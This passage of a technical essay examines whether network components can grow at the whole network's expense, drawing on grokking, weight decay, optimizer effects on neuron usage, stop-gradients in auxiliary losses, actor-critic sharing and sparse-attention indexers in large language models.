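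They measure the model's preference for the right verb as the difference in log probability between it and the wrong verb. Necessity is the fraction of this preference that disappears when they replace the activity of a set of components with its average. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves towards a complete reversal when they instead insert the components' activity from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number. In the fully trained model, the preference was 3.48. Replacing the activity of one attention head and 18 neurons with its average reduced the preference to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Inserting their activity from the other sentence changed it to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%.

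To follow the circuit over time, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject noun and estimated how many of the top ones they needed for at least 50% on both measures:

| Training step | Neurons needed |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 |
| 5,000 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42 |
| 18,000 | 21 |
| 50,000 | 41 |
| 143,000 | 31 |

The model had already learned agreement by step 2,000, so most of this concentration happened afterwards. Its accuracy fell from 99.0% to 94.8% over the same period, while its average preference for the right verb rose slightly, from 3.21 to 3.48. Most runs of a smaller model also ended with far fewer neurons than at step 2,000. In one run that had a sudden rise in training loss, the number of neurons instead increased from 35 to 255.

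Early on, two attention heads in the last layer carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. Many of the neurons stayed in the circuit throughout and gradually began to feed the new head instead of the old one.

By the ablation measure, the new head gained and the old one lost. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit may have served as a scaffold for a more specialised one, but they haven't tested this. The small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the change made the whole network worse, because Pythia is trained to predict the next word in all kinds of text, and agreement is a tiny part of that. Similarly, some neurons in the final circuit seem to make the correct verb less likely. They look harmful when only agreement is measured, but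 they may help the network predict other text.

### The test for each case

Three questions separate a selfish part from one that merely looks like it:

- Which measure of gain rises?
- Who pays? It could be the training objective, the task loss alone, performance on other data, or only another part.
- Which premise of the shared-loss argument failed, and does that failure explain the gain?

A part of a network is comparable to the t haplotype only if its influence grows, the whole network does worse as a result, and a failed premise explains both. The new attention head in Pythia-1b meets only the first condition. Its ablation effect rose, but the only clear loss was to another head, and there is no evidence that this required a premise to fail.

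## Weight decay and competing circuits in networks that learn modular addition

Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero throughout training. In its simplest form, it adds to the training objective a penalty proportional to the sum of all squared parameters, so a part of the network could in principle gain while the task loss rises. The best-studied example comes from small networks that learn modular addition. Two circuits can answer the training questions correctly, but only one works on new questions.

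### Grokking

In addition modulo 31, for example, 20 + 15 gives 4, and there are 31 × 31 = 961 pairs of numbers. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on 60% of the pairs and tested them on the rest. The networks answered every training pair correctly after about 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. At epoch 300 they got every test pair wrong, and their test accuracy first passed 95% between epochs 1,220 and 1,450. Researchers first reported this delayed jump in test accuracy, called grokking, in 2021.

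A network that has grokked modular addition represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It does this at several frequencies k at once. The logit of a possible answer c, which is the score the network gives it, is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/31).

Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer, and some terms are smaller when it is wrong, so the sum is largest for the right answer. Before grokking, the network relies on a circuit that memorises the training pairs and gives no useful answer for other pairs.

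### Why weight decay favours one circuit

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for why training replaces a memorising circuit that already answers every training question correctly. Even at perfect accuracy, the usual loss for such tasks keeps falling as the right answer's logit rises further above the others. Larger logits require larger weights, however, which increase the weight-decay penalty. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can lower the sum of loss and penalty by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. The change comes late because the generalising circuit takes longer to learn.

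Suppose the two circuits give the same logits on the training data, but the memorising circuit needs a weight vector twice as long. The penalty is proportional to squared length, so the memorising circuit's penalty is four times as large. Let the generalising circuit supply a share s of a fixed total logit and the memorising circuit supply 1 − s. The share that minimises the total penalty depends on how the penalty increases with a circuit's output.

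If doubling the output requires doubling the weights, the penalty grows with the square of the output. The total penalty is then s² + 4(1 − s)², which is lowest at s = 0.8. If the output passes through two layers, multiplying the weights of both by √2 doubles it, so the penalty grows in proportion to the output. The total is then s + 4(1 − s), which is lowest at s = 1.

| Share from the generalising circuit | Penalty, quadratic | Penalty, linear |
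|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.0 |

In the quadratic case, a weak memorising circuit persists even though it makes mistakes on new pairs, because a little of it adds so little penalty that the objective is lower with it than without it. With more than two layers in sequence, the penalty grows more slowly than the output, and the efficient circuit again ends up producing all of the output.

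Varma and colleagues also simulated two such circuits, with a penalty between linear and quadratic. The generalising circuit started with a much smaller weight, which made it slower to learn. It began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising circuit. When they made the generalising circuit the less efficient of the two, it never grew. When both circuits learned equally fast, the test loss fell immediately, without the delay that defines grokking.

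### Ungrokking

A memorising circuit has to store more information for almost every new training pair, while a circuit that adds angles handles new pairs without changing. Memorisation should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random answers, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that the generalising circuit supplied over 95% of the output. As the number of examples increased, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce a given logit, but the generalising networks didn't.

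This implies a critical dataset size, below which memorisation is the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would stop generalising if training continued on a small enough subset of the data, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 pairs, until they reached 100% test accuracy. They then continued training on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training pairs stayed at 100%. With about 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks settled at around 70% test accuracy. The final test accuracy hardly depended on weight decay strength, as expected from the theory, because changing the strength scales both circuits' penalties equally.

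Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs. At least six clearly showed what they call semi-grokking, a late rise to only partial test accuracy. One ended at 83%, and another stayed at about 55% for ten million epochs before reaching 100%, possibly because it found a more efficient generalising circuit. However, the critical size does not depend only on the task. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% test accuracy, which ungrokked networks kept with half as many.

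Ungrokking looks like a takeover by a harmful part. The memorising circuit grows, the generalising circuit shrinks, and the network gets worse at addition. But the pairs on which it gets worse are no longer in the training data. On the pairs that remain, memorisation gives the same answers with shorter weights, so the training objective improves. Varma and colleagues also found that networks starting from a generalising solution ended with a lower training loss than networks trained on the same small datasets from random weights. The ungrokked networks were therefore not stuck in an unusually poor solution. The cost falls on other data, which the shared-loss argument never covered. (These experiments used AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so whether they minimise a single function at all is a further question.)

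### Grokking without weight decay

Stronger weight decay makes grokking happen sooner, up to a point. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fits 297 runs that grokked and finds that the delay is proportional to the decay strength to the power −0.64, so doubling the decay shortens the delay by about 36%. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) finds that both too little and too much decay prevent generalisation. In Sager and colleagues' runs, all five networks generalised at each of four strengths from 0.0001 to 0.003. None of the five without decay generalised within 15,000 epochs, and at a strength of 0.01 the networks couldn't even fit the training data.

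Sager and colleagues also measured how much of a network's weight vector lay in directions where small changes didn't affect its training outputs. Weight decay can shrink this component without worsening the fit. They compared nine learning rules at epoch 300, when no network could answer any test pairs yet. The component was already shorter in every run that later generalised than in every run that didn't. This agrees with the efficiency account, although when they varied the settings of one rule, no single threshold separated the runs that generalised from those that didn't.

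Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without any decay and while the norm of their weights was growing. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that generalised without decay and then lost that ability after very long training on the same dataset. The efficiency account doesn't predict this collapse, because it assumes weight decay and attributes ungrokking to training on a smaller dataset. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent has some additional tendency to favour efficient circuits, which works alongside any weight decay.

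### The condition for growth

Weight decay changes the earlier identity that linked a part's growth to its usefulness. Let w again be the part's outgoing weights, and let the objective be the task loss L plus (λ/2)|w|², where λ is the strength of the decay. The slopes of the objective are ∇L + λw, so under gradient flow

d/dt (½|w|²) = −w · ∇L − λ|w|².

The first term on the right is the part's marginal benefit, the rate at which the task loss falls as its gate is increased from 1. The part grows only if this benefit exceeds λ times its squared weight length, so a small positive benefit may not be enough.

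In the small network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, suppose the input is 2 and a stays at 0.5. The output then equals b, and the task loss is (b − 3)². Without decay, b grows to 3. With λ = 0.5, it stops at 2.4. A network that started at b = 3 would shrink to 2.4, and its task loss would rise from 0 to 0.36. But the objective would fall from 2.25 to 1.80, because the penalty falls by more than the task loss rises.

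With weight decay, parts with zero slopes shrink exponentially instead of staying as they are. This would gradually remove a branch that no training example activates, such as the catastrophic one behind the digit classifier's factoring check.

*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives the dynamics of whole neurons in networks with one hidden layer. Let r be the length of a neuron's incoming weights, including its bias, and a its single outgoing weight. Weight decay makes a² − r² shrink exponentially, so surviving neurons approach a balanced state in which |a| = r. In this state, the product A = |a|r, called the neuron's amplitude in the paper, sets the strength of its contribution, and the penalty on the neuron is exactly λA. A balanced neuron grows only if increasing its amplitude would lower the task loss at a rate greater than λ, a threshold that is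 the same for every neuron.

Their main experiment fits a simple curve through four training points with 200 neurons and large starting weights. The network fits the points quickly, and the task loss reaches its minimum at epoch 447. Decay then shrinks the neurons until their amplitudes level off around epoch 16,000. In the theory, the errors on the training points grow as the neurons shrink, because smaller neurons cannot cancel them as effectively. The errors also determine which directions of the incoming weights would reduce them most. The incoming weights slowly turn towards those directions, and by epoch 80,000 the neurons have formed a few tight groups, which is called condensation. Neurons that point in the same direction compute the same feature up to a scale factor, so each group acts like one neuron.

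The learned curve approaches the intended one over the same period, and the test loss falls late, as in grokking. The compression raises the task loss on the training points, but the objective falls throughout. Condensation also shows that many neurons can survive competition for weight by becoming nearly identical. The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer, and they don't guarantee that the neurons settle on the directions in the intended function. In further experiments, the neurons settled on more directions than the intended function contained.

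### Why some neurons fall out of use

Varma and colleagues compare different algorithms, whereas Sager and colleagues keep the algorithm fixed and study how many neurons carry it out. Their main networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learn addition modulo 31. They train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. The weight decay is coupled, so Adam rescales it together with the gradient.

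The number of effective neurons estimates how many neurons a layer uses. It equals the square of the summed lengths of the neurons' outgoing weight vectors, divided by the sum of the squared lengths. Two neurons with lengths 3 and 1 count as 16/10 = 1.6 effective neurons, while two of equal length count as 2. The first hidden layer of a trained network had about 154 effective neurons out of 256. About 84 of the 256 were nearly unused, with outgoing weight vectors less than a tenth of the average length.

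Sager and colleagues suspected that this depended on how much gradient each neuron received. They call the length of the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights its "credit". In a second set of networks, they rescaled these gradients at every step so that every neuron in the layer received the average credit, without changing any gradient's direction. The effective number of neurons rose from 154 to 254, and none was nearly unused. The training loss changed by no more than a few percent. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%, but the networks used the same angle-adding algorithm.

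Because weight length can be misleading, the researchers also removed each neuron in turn and measured how much the right answer's logit changed. The same formula, applied to these changes, gave an effective share of 42% of the layer in the ordinary networks and 80% in the equalised ones. This difference is smaller than the one based on weight length, but still large.

The concentration forms during the delay before grokking. When the networks first fitted the training data, almost all neurons had similar outgoing weights. The effective share had fallen to about 60% by the time test accuracy reached 95%, and it stayed there when training continued to 200,000 epochs. Switching a grokked network to equal credit reversed the concentration, raising its effective share above 95% within 300 epochs.

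### Credit relative to weight decay

Equalising the gradients changes both the size of each neuron's gradient and its size relative to the neuron's weight decay. A further experiment separated these two effects by rescaling the gradient, the decay or both. Each neuron's scaling factor was the average credit divided by that neuron's credit.

| Change to each neuron | Effective share | Nearly unused neurons | Test accuracy |
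|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84 | 99.5% |
| Gradient multiplied by the factor | 99% | 0 | 97.6% |
| Decay divided by the factor | 99% | 0 | 97.9% |
| Gradient and decay both multiplied | 57% | 92 | 99.6% |

The results depend on the ratio of gradient to decay. Reducing the decay of low-credit neurons works as well as increasing their gradients, and scaling gradients and decay together leaves the circuit concentrated. Sager and colleagues conclude that a neuron stays in use when its credit is large relative to the part of its update that doesn't come from the gradient. That part is usually weight decay, but it can also be a small constant in Adam's formula or the decay of an adjustable multiplier on the neuron's input or output.

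Other controls rule out several simpler explanations. Holding the length of the incoming weights fixed raised the effective share only to 66%, and changing the learning rate and decay strength kept it between 53% and 63%. The optimizer Lion gives every neuron an update of equal length but still produced a concentrated circuit, because it too combines the decay with the gradient before computing the update. Dropout did spread the circuit, but it also changes the training objective.

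In the most revealing control, the researchers replaced the neurons' natural credit with randomly assigned amounts. When they kept the assignment fixed, the final concentration followed the inequality they had imposed. When they instead shuffled the ordinary amounts among the neurons at every step, the effective share rose to 99%. A neuron could therefore end up with more influence than its neighbours just by consistently receiving more credit, even if it computed nothing better.

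Each circuit has advantages. The spread-out networks were more robust when researchers deleted neurons at random. When they removed neurons in order of outgoing weight, smallest first, the concentrated networks kept at least 90% test accuracy with 62% of the layer removed, compared with 20% for the spread-out ones. The concentrated networks also learned subtraction faster, in 640 epochs instead of 1,540. Much of this speed advantage came from the nearly unused neurons. In a follow-up experiment, removing them beforehand increased the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. Neurons that contribute almost nothing to addition can thus be useful later, although the training objective does not reward keeping them for that purpose.

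### Does Adam misprice the neurons?

Adam makes coupled weight decay behave very differently from decoupled decay. Suppose a weight of 1 has a steady task-loss slope of −0.0005, so increasing it would help slightly. With a decay strength of 0.001, the decay term is +0.001 and the total slope is +0.0005. Adam divides this total by its typical size, which is also 0.0005. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first steps are approximately:

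| Update rule | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent on loss plus penalty | −0.0000005 |
| Adam with coupled decay | −0.001 |
| AdamW (decoupled decay) | +0.000999 |

Adam with coupled decay shrinks the weight 2,000 times faster than plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales only the slope of the task loss, which is negative, so the weight grows.

Plain gradient descent and Adam both shrink this weight, and both would stop at 0.5, where the slope of the loss and the decay cancel. With steady slopes, Adam therefore changes how fast the weights of a neuron with small gradients shrink, but not where they settle. The speed can still matter in a real network, because a neuron's incoming weights get smaller gradients as its outgoing weights shrink, and a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights and bias have reached zero gets no gradient at all. Fast decay could therefore eliminate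 a neuron that would have become useful later.

For modular addition, the evidence points to the weight penalty itself. Gradient descent with momentum doesn't rescale individual parameters, yet with coupled decay it produced an effective share of 53%, lower than Adam's. In a separate comparison, Sager and colleagues found an average total weight length of 26.10 in the ordinary networks and 26.65 in the equalised ones. At their decay strength, the penalties were about 0.341 and 0.355. The task loss was about 0.040 in both, to within a few percent, so the ordinary, more concentrated networks had the lower training objective. Equalisation departs from the common penalty by effectively reducing the decay of neurons that receive little credit.

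Results from a wide transformer trained with AdamW support the same reading. Its gradients became so small that the constant in Adam's denominator, which is there to prevent division by zero, dominated the denominator. When that happens, AdamW behaves almost like gradient descent with one common penalty. The network used only 61% of its neurons. Dividing the constant by each neuron's equalisation factor raised that share to 98%.

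The result for language models is less favourable to coupled decay. Sager and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter model on simple stories and counted the nearly unused units in its feed-forward layers:

| Training method | Nearly unused units | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, coupled decay | 24% | 1.378 |
| Adam, decay balanced for each unit | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| Adam, gradient equalised but ratio to decay kept | 31% | 1.388 |
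| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 |

Balancing kept the average decay the same but made it weaker for units with small gradients. Validation loss, measured on text outside the training set, improved in every run, by 0.007 to 0.014. The ordinary setting therefore left idle some units that could have slightly improved the model. The comparison doesn't show whether Adam eliminated them too quickly or whether using the same penalty for every unit was a poor choice for this task. Validation loss excludes the penalty, so the model with idle units may still have had the lower training objective. AdamW's larger advantage is harder to interpret because it used a different decay strength.

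In both the addition networks and the language model, some neurons keep their influence while others lose it, but neither case shows a conflict between the neurons and the network. The surviving neurons in the addition networks carry out the same algorithm as before, and there is no sign that they gain by making the network worse. In the language model, the idle units lose influence and the predictions get worse, which looks more like wasted capacity than some units gaining at the model's expense.

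When weight decay is a term in a single objective, the shared-loss argument guarantees that no part's own update raises that objective, though the task loss may rise. This guarantee can fail if an optimizer balances gradient and decay differently for different parts. Useful neurons may then shrink while less useful ones persist because of how the optimizer treats them. The experiment with randomly assigned credit shows that such treatment can determine which neurons gain influence. The random credit also made the networks slightly less accurate on test pairs. But the researchers chose the assignment, and no neuron could increase its own credit by harming the network.

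## Auxiliary losses that reach only some of the parameters

Weight decay applies to every parameter of a network. Developers also add auxiliary losses, which train a network to do something besides its main task, such as predicting several words ahead. If the gradient of an auxiliary loss reaches every parameter, training still descends one function, as it does with weight decay, and only the task loss can get worse. But developers can block the auxiliary gradient from some of the parameters. Different parts of the network then descend different functions, so the first premise of the shared-loss argument fails.

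The stop-gradient is the usual tool for limiting which parameters an auxiliary loss updates. *FineART* (2026), a paper on robot control, defines it as an operation that leaves a value unchanged when the network computes its output but treats that value as a constant when backpropagation computes the gradients. As a result, no gradient from the loss passes back through the value to the parameters that produced it.

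### A two-parameter example

Take two parameters, a and b, with a task loss L and an auxiliary term M:

L = ½(a − b)² + ½b² and M = ½(a − b − 1)².

The task loss L is lowest when a and b are both 0, and the auxiliary term M is lowest when a is 1 above b. If both parameters descend L + M, a settles 0.5 above b, halfway between the gaps of 0 and 1 that minimise L and M. There, the gap-dependent gradients on b cancel, leaving only the gradient of ½b², so b settles at 0.

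If M's gradient is now blocked from b, b descends L alone. The parameter a still settles 0.5 above b, but M no longer offsets the pull on b towards a. So b rises, and a rises with it, keeping the same distance, until b is pulled equally towards a and towards 0.

| | Both descend L + M | b descends L alone |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0.5 |
| Task loss L | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Auxiliary term M | 0.125 | 0.125 |
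| L + M | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The second resting point is stable. Under gradient flow, any deviation from it shrinks exponentially, at rates of about 0.59 and 3.41 along two directions.

The pushes on the parameters are −2a + 2b + 1 for a and a − 2b for b. Their cross-derivatives are 2 and 1, so this update is not the gradient of any function. As in the earlier two-choice example, though, a different learning rate removes the mismatch. Halving the push on a makes both cross-derivatives 1, and the pushes are then the downhill slopes of L − a/2, which is the task loss with a reward for making a larger. The two parameters therefore descend this function, rather than L or L + M, with a moving at twice the normal rate.

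By the earlier test, a gains at the network's expense. Compared with joint training, blocked training doubles both the value of a and the task loss. It also increases the ablation effect of a: setting a to 0 while leaving b in place would raise L + M by 1 after blocked training, but by only 0.25 after joint training. The stop-gradient explains all three changes. However, a does its auxiliary job no better than before, and L + M, the sum it is trained to reduce, is higher. The auxiliary term itself also accounts for half of the task loss after blocked training, because without M both parameters would settle at 0 and the task loss would be zero.

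Other choices of M give different results. With M = ½(a + 2b − 1)², blocking makes the cross-derivatives −1 and 1, and no positive learning rates can make them equal. The parameters spiral into their resting point. But the task loss there is 0.040, slightly lower than the 0.041 under joint training, so losing the common function doesn't necessarily hurt the main task.

### When the dependence runs one way

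In the first example, a grows only if the task loss depends on it. In many networks that use stop-gradients, the task loss doesn't depend on the parameters trained by the auxiliary loss. Suppose an auxiliary head takes input from the main network but its output never enters the task loss. With a stop-gradient between them, the main network trains exactly as if the head were absent, so the head can't raise the task loss. The update still fails the cross-derivative test, because the main network's parameters affect the head's update but the head's parameters don't affect the main network's update.

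Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, has this kind of one-way dependence built in. It estimates the future reward V(s) that follows from each state s. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the estimate's error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The method moves the parameters along δ∇V(s). A true gradient step on ½δ² would also adjust V(s′), since δ depends on that too, but temporal-difference learning leaves this term out, as *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) explains. This amounts to a stop-gradient on the later estimate.

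Barnard showed in 1993 that the resulting update isn't the gradient of any function, and *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) gives an argument by contradiction for linear estimates. A two-state chain is enough to check it. Let state 1 lead to state 2 with reward r₁, and state 2 lead to the end with reward r₂. If each state has its own parameter, the pushes are

F₁ = r₁ + γV₂ − V₁ and F₂ = r₂ − V₂.

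The cross-derivatives, γ and 0, differ, but V₂ and V₁ still settle at their correct values, r₂ and r₁ + γr₂. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (2020) proves that, for linear estimates in general, the average update is a "splitting" of the gradient of a quadratic function. It makes the same progress towards the solution as the gradient would, up to a constant factor, but may also move sideways. If the sequence of states is statistically reversible, the sideways movement disappears and the update is exactly a gradient.

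These guarantees don't cover every use of the method. Suppose two states have estimates w and 2w, all rewards are 0, and training uses only the move from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, the push on w is 1.8w − w = 0.8w, so any nonzero estimate grows without limit, although the correct value is 0. No part of the network gains at another's expense, because there is only one parameter. The update also passes the cross-derivative test, as any one-parameter update must. But following a common function protects a network's performance only if the function measures that performance. Here the push moves w downhill on −0.4w², which has nothing to do with accurate prediction.

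In layer-by-layer training, each layer has its own local loss, and stop-gradients keep later layers' losses from changing earlier layers. An early layer can then do well on its own loss while discarding information that a later layer needs. For example, suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 otherwise. If the first layer and its local readout are both linear, their best prediction is 0.5 regardless of the switches, so preserving either switch's setting doesn't reduce the local loss. With weight decay, the layer would gradually lose both settings, which would make the network's final output worse without making any part of the network grow.

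### Conflicts over shared layers

Auxiliary losses that do reach shared layers can pull them in different directions. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Yu and colleagues call two tasks' gradients conflicting if the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees. Their remedy is to remove from each conflicting gradient the component that points against the other.

If two losses have gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1) with respect to two shared parameters, a step against the sum, (1, 1), lowers the first loss at a rate of 2 and leaves the second unchanged. Gradient surgery changes the gradients to (1, 1) and (0, 1). A step against their new sum, (1, 2), still lowers the first loss at the same rate, and it also lowers the second at a rate of 1.

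Yu and colleagues report that this substantially improved learning. But as *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out, the method has no clear objective at each step, whereas the ordinary sum of the task losses is a clear objective even when the tasks conflict badly. With that sum, two tasks can compete for the same parameters while every part's update still lowers the total, so conflict between tasks is not evidence of conflict between parts. Yu and colleagues' method gives up this shared objective, but the change is meant to help the tasks.

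Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning raise the same problem. An actor chooses actions, a critic predicts the reward that will follow, and training uses the critic's predictions to improve the actor. The two often share their early layers. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), those layers may become good for prediction but poor for choosing actions if the critic's loss dominates. If the actor's loss dominates, the critic may become inaccurate and destabilise training.

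Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with a robot inspector on an assembly line. The actor needs to know only whether to accept or reject the current part. The critic has to predict total reward, which depends on more than the current decision. In experiments on a set of video games, they measured what information the early layers carried when actor and critic shared them and when each had its own:

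| Information in the layers | Actor's own, against shared | Critic's own, against shared |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the program is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the program took | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Separate layers carried more information about future reward in both cases, so sharing had not simply favoured the critic. The researchers argue that one set of layers generally can't be optimal for both the actor and the critic. The critic still influences the actor when their layers are separate, because its predictions enter the actor's updates.

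Blocking the critic's gradient into shared layers can help, with no need for a second set of layers. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training an actor and critic with transformers on simulated movement tasks, with three runs of each. The actor and critic had separate transformers, shared one that both updated, or shared one that only the actor updated. Separate transformers and the shared one that only the actor updated performed similarly. When both updated the shared transformer, performance collapsed and gradients grew to extreme values.

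Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting gradients, which fits the improvement after blocking one of them. But the experiment isn't a clean test of what happens when the parts of a network stop descending a common function. The critic learns by temporal differences, so even the version with both gradients wasn't descending a single function. The collapse also hurt the whole system, with no sign that the critic benefited.

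### What auxiliary losses cost language models

Language models usually learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Many also learn to predict tokens further ahead, using small extra heads attached to the main network. These predictions can speed up text generation because the model can draft several tokens and check them together. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the models trained this way.

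To measure how much extra heads worsen next-token prediction, Teoh trained models of four sizes on about 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Some models had three extra heads, whose loss trained the whole main network and had the same weight as the next-token loss. The table gives perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token and whose logarithm is the next-token loss. The last column is for models in which Teoh changed the gradient that the extra heads send back.

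| Parameters | Next token only | With extra heads | Extra heads, changed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 15.95 |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 13.55 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 11.72 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |

The extra loss raised perplexity by 4.9% in the smallest model and 3.0% in the largest. This increase is consistent with the shared-loss argument, since all the parameters were trained to reduce one weighted sum of losses. In the largest model, average accuracy on a set of language tests was nearly unchanged, at 56.75% without the extra heads and 56.80% with them. After further training on code or mathematics, the model with extra heads did better on most tests, though its score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 24.8% to 23.2%.

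The changed gradient makes use of an exact decomposition. Let p be an extra head's predicted probabilities for some token, q the model's own prediction for the same token one or more steps later, and x the token that actually appears. The error that drives the auxiliary gradient is

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

The first term pulls the extra head towards the model's better-informed later prediction, and the second is the error in that later prediction. The second term made up about 80% of the auxiliary gradient in the main network. Teoh found that moving the main network's output a small distance along the first term lowered the next-token loss, while moving it along the second raised the loss.

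Teoh's method sends only the first component into the extra heads and the main network, while the final output layer still receives the full error. Next-token prediction improves even though different parts of the model are trained on different losses. The change recovers almost half of the lost perplexity in the largest model, but 4% in the smallest. *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) also uses a stop-gradient to protect the main predictions by treating them as fixed targets for the extra heads.

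Another common auxiliary loss applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks called experts. Without some correction, the router may neglect most of them. The usual load-balancing loss, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) states it, is

n(f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ),

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. The loss is 1 if all experts share the work equally and n if one expert does everything. An underused expert can thus gain tokens whether or not it handles them well.

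Balancing seems to help, but the gradient of the balancing loss can still interfere with the main task. In *OLMoE* (2024), adding the loss with a small weight lowered the task loss, both in training and on held-out data, compared with no balancing at all. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports that a large balancing loss impairs performance, and that models of up to 3 billion parameters did better with a different balancing method.

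The alternative method gives each expert a bias that makes the router choose it more or less often. After each batch, the bias falls for overloaded experts and rises for underloaded ones. This adjustment doesn't depend on the loss, so an idle expert would get more tokens even if it were useless. But it would also get gradients from those tokens, which train it to be useful. In the reported results, the method helped the model.

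### Blocked gradients in current large models

Published reports document stop-gradients in several current systems. In the large language models DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M3, they keep the gradients of an auxiliary loss in the attention layers from reaching the main network. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot models, describes a similar method as a refinement that developers use with several types of design. It is unknown how common stop-gradients are overall, because many developers of large models don't publish such details. Shared actor-critic layers aren't an issue in every model that uses reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, has no critic during reinforcement learning and instead compares each answer's reward with the average for other answers to the same question.

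The robot method is called knowledge insulation. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) start with a network already trained on images and text and add an "action expert", a smaller, untrained network that produces precise movements. They stop the action expert's gradient from reaching the original network, which instead learns to predict movements in a coarser form. The action expert depends on the original network, which takes no input from it.

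The researchers compared this with the same design without the stop-gradient. When a robot had to put named objects in a drawer, letting the gradient through made it worse at following instructions. On a table-clearing task, the version without the stop-gradient did well after training on one type of robot but completed less of the task after training on many. Freezing the original network altogether failed, because its existing knowledge wasn't enough to control a robot.

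The damage to instruction-following is mainly worse performance on data other than the robot movements. The loss on robot movements doesn't fully measure what the original network learned from images and text, so training can erase some of that knowledge while the loss falls. When Driess and colleagues included general image-and-text data in the training, the unblocked version followed instructions well in several tests. The shared-loss argument would predict this, because the objective now covered more of the knowledge that training could erase.

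The sparse attention in DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M3 is closer to the two-parameter example. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Sparse attention uses a small component called an indexer to select a limited number of tokens for the main attention, up to 2,048 in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The task loss can't train the indexer directly because selecting a token is a yes-or-no choice, which provides no useful gradient. Instead, an auxiliary loss trains the indexer to match how the main attention distributes its weight. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the main model. *IndexCache* (2026) also describes this arrangement.

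Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, trained a 10-billion-parameter pilot model without the stop-gradient. When the auxiliary loss had a large weight, occasional bursts in its gradient made the language-modelling loss diverge within a few hundred steps. At smaller weights, training was stable but scores on general benchmarks gradually declined. Blocking the gradient fixed both problems. The researchers suggest that the main model had made its own attention simpler and therefore easier to imitate. But their loss treats the main attention as a fixed target, so its gradient doesn't directly reward simpler attention, and the cause remains uncertain.

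With the stop-gradient, both conditions from the two-parameter example hold. The task loss depends on the indexer's choices, and the main model adapts to those choices but gets no gradient from the indexer's auxiliary loss. After an initial stage, the auxiliary loss covers only the tokens the indexer has selected. If the indexer leaves out a useful token, neither loss provides a gradient at that step that would bring the token back. Lai and colleagues found that selecting tokens from the start of training gave worse results than first training the indexer alongside full attention. They attributed this to poor early choices.

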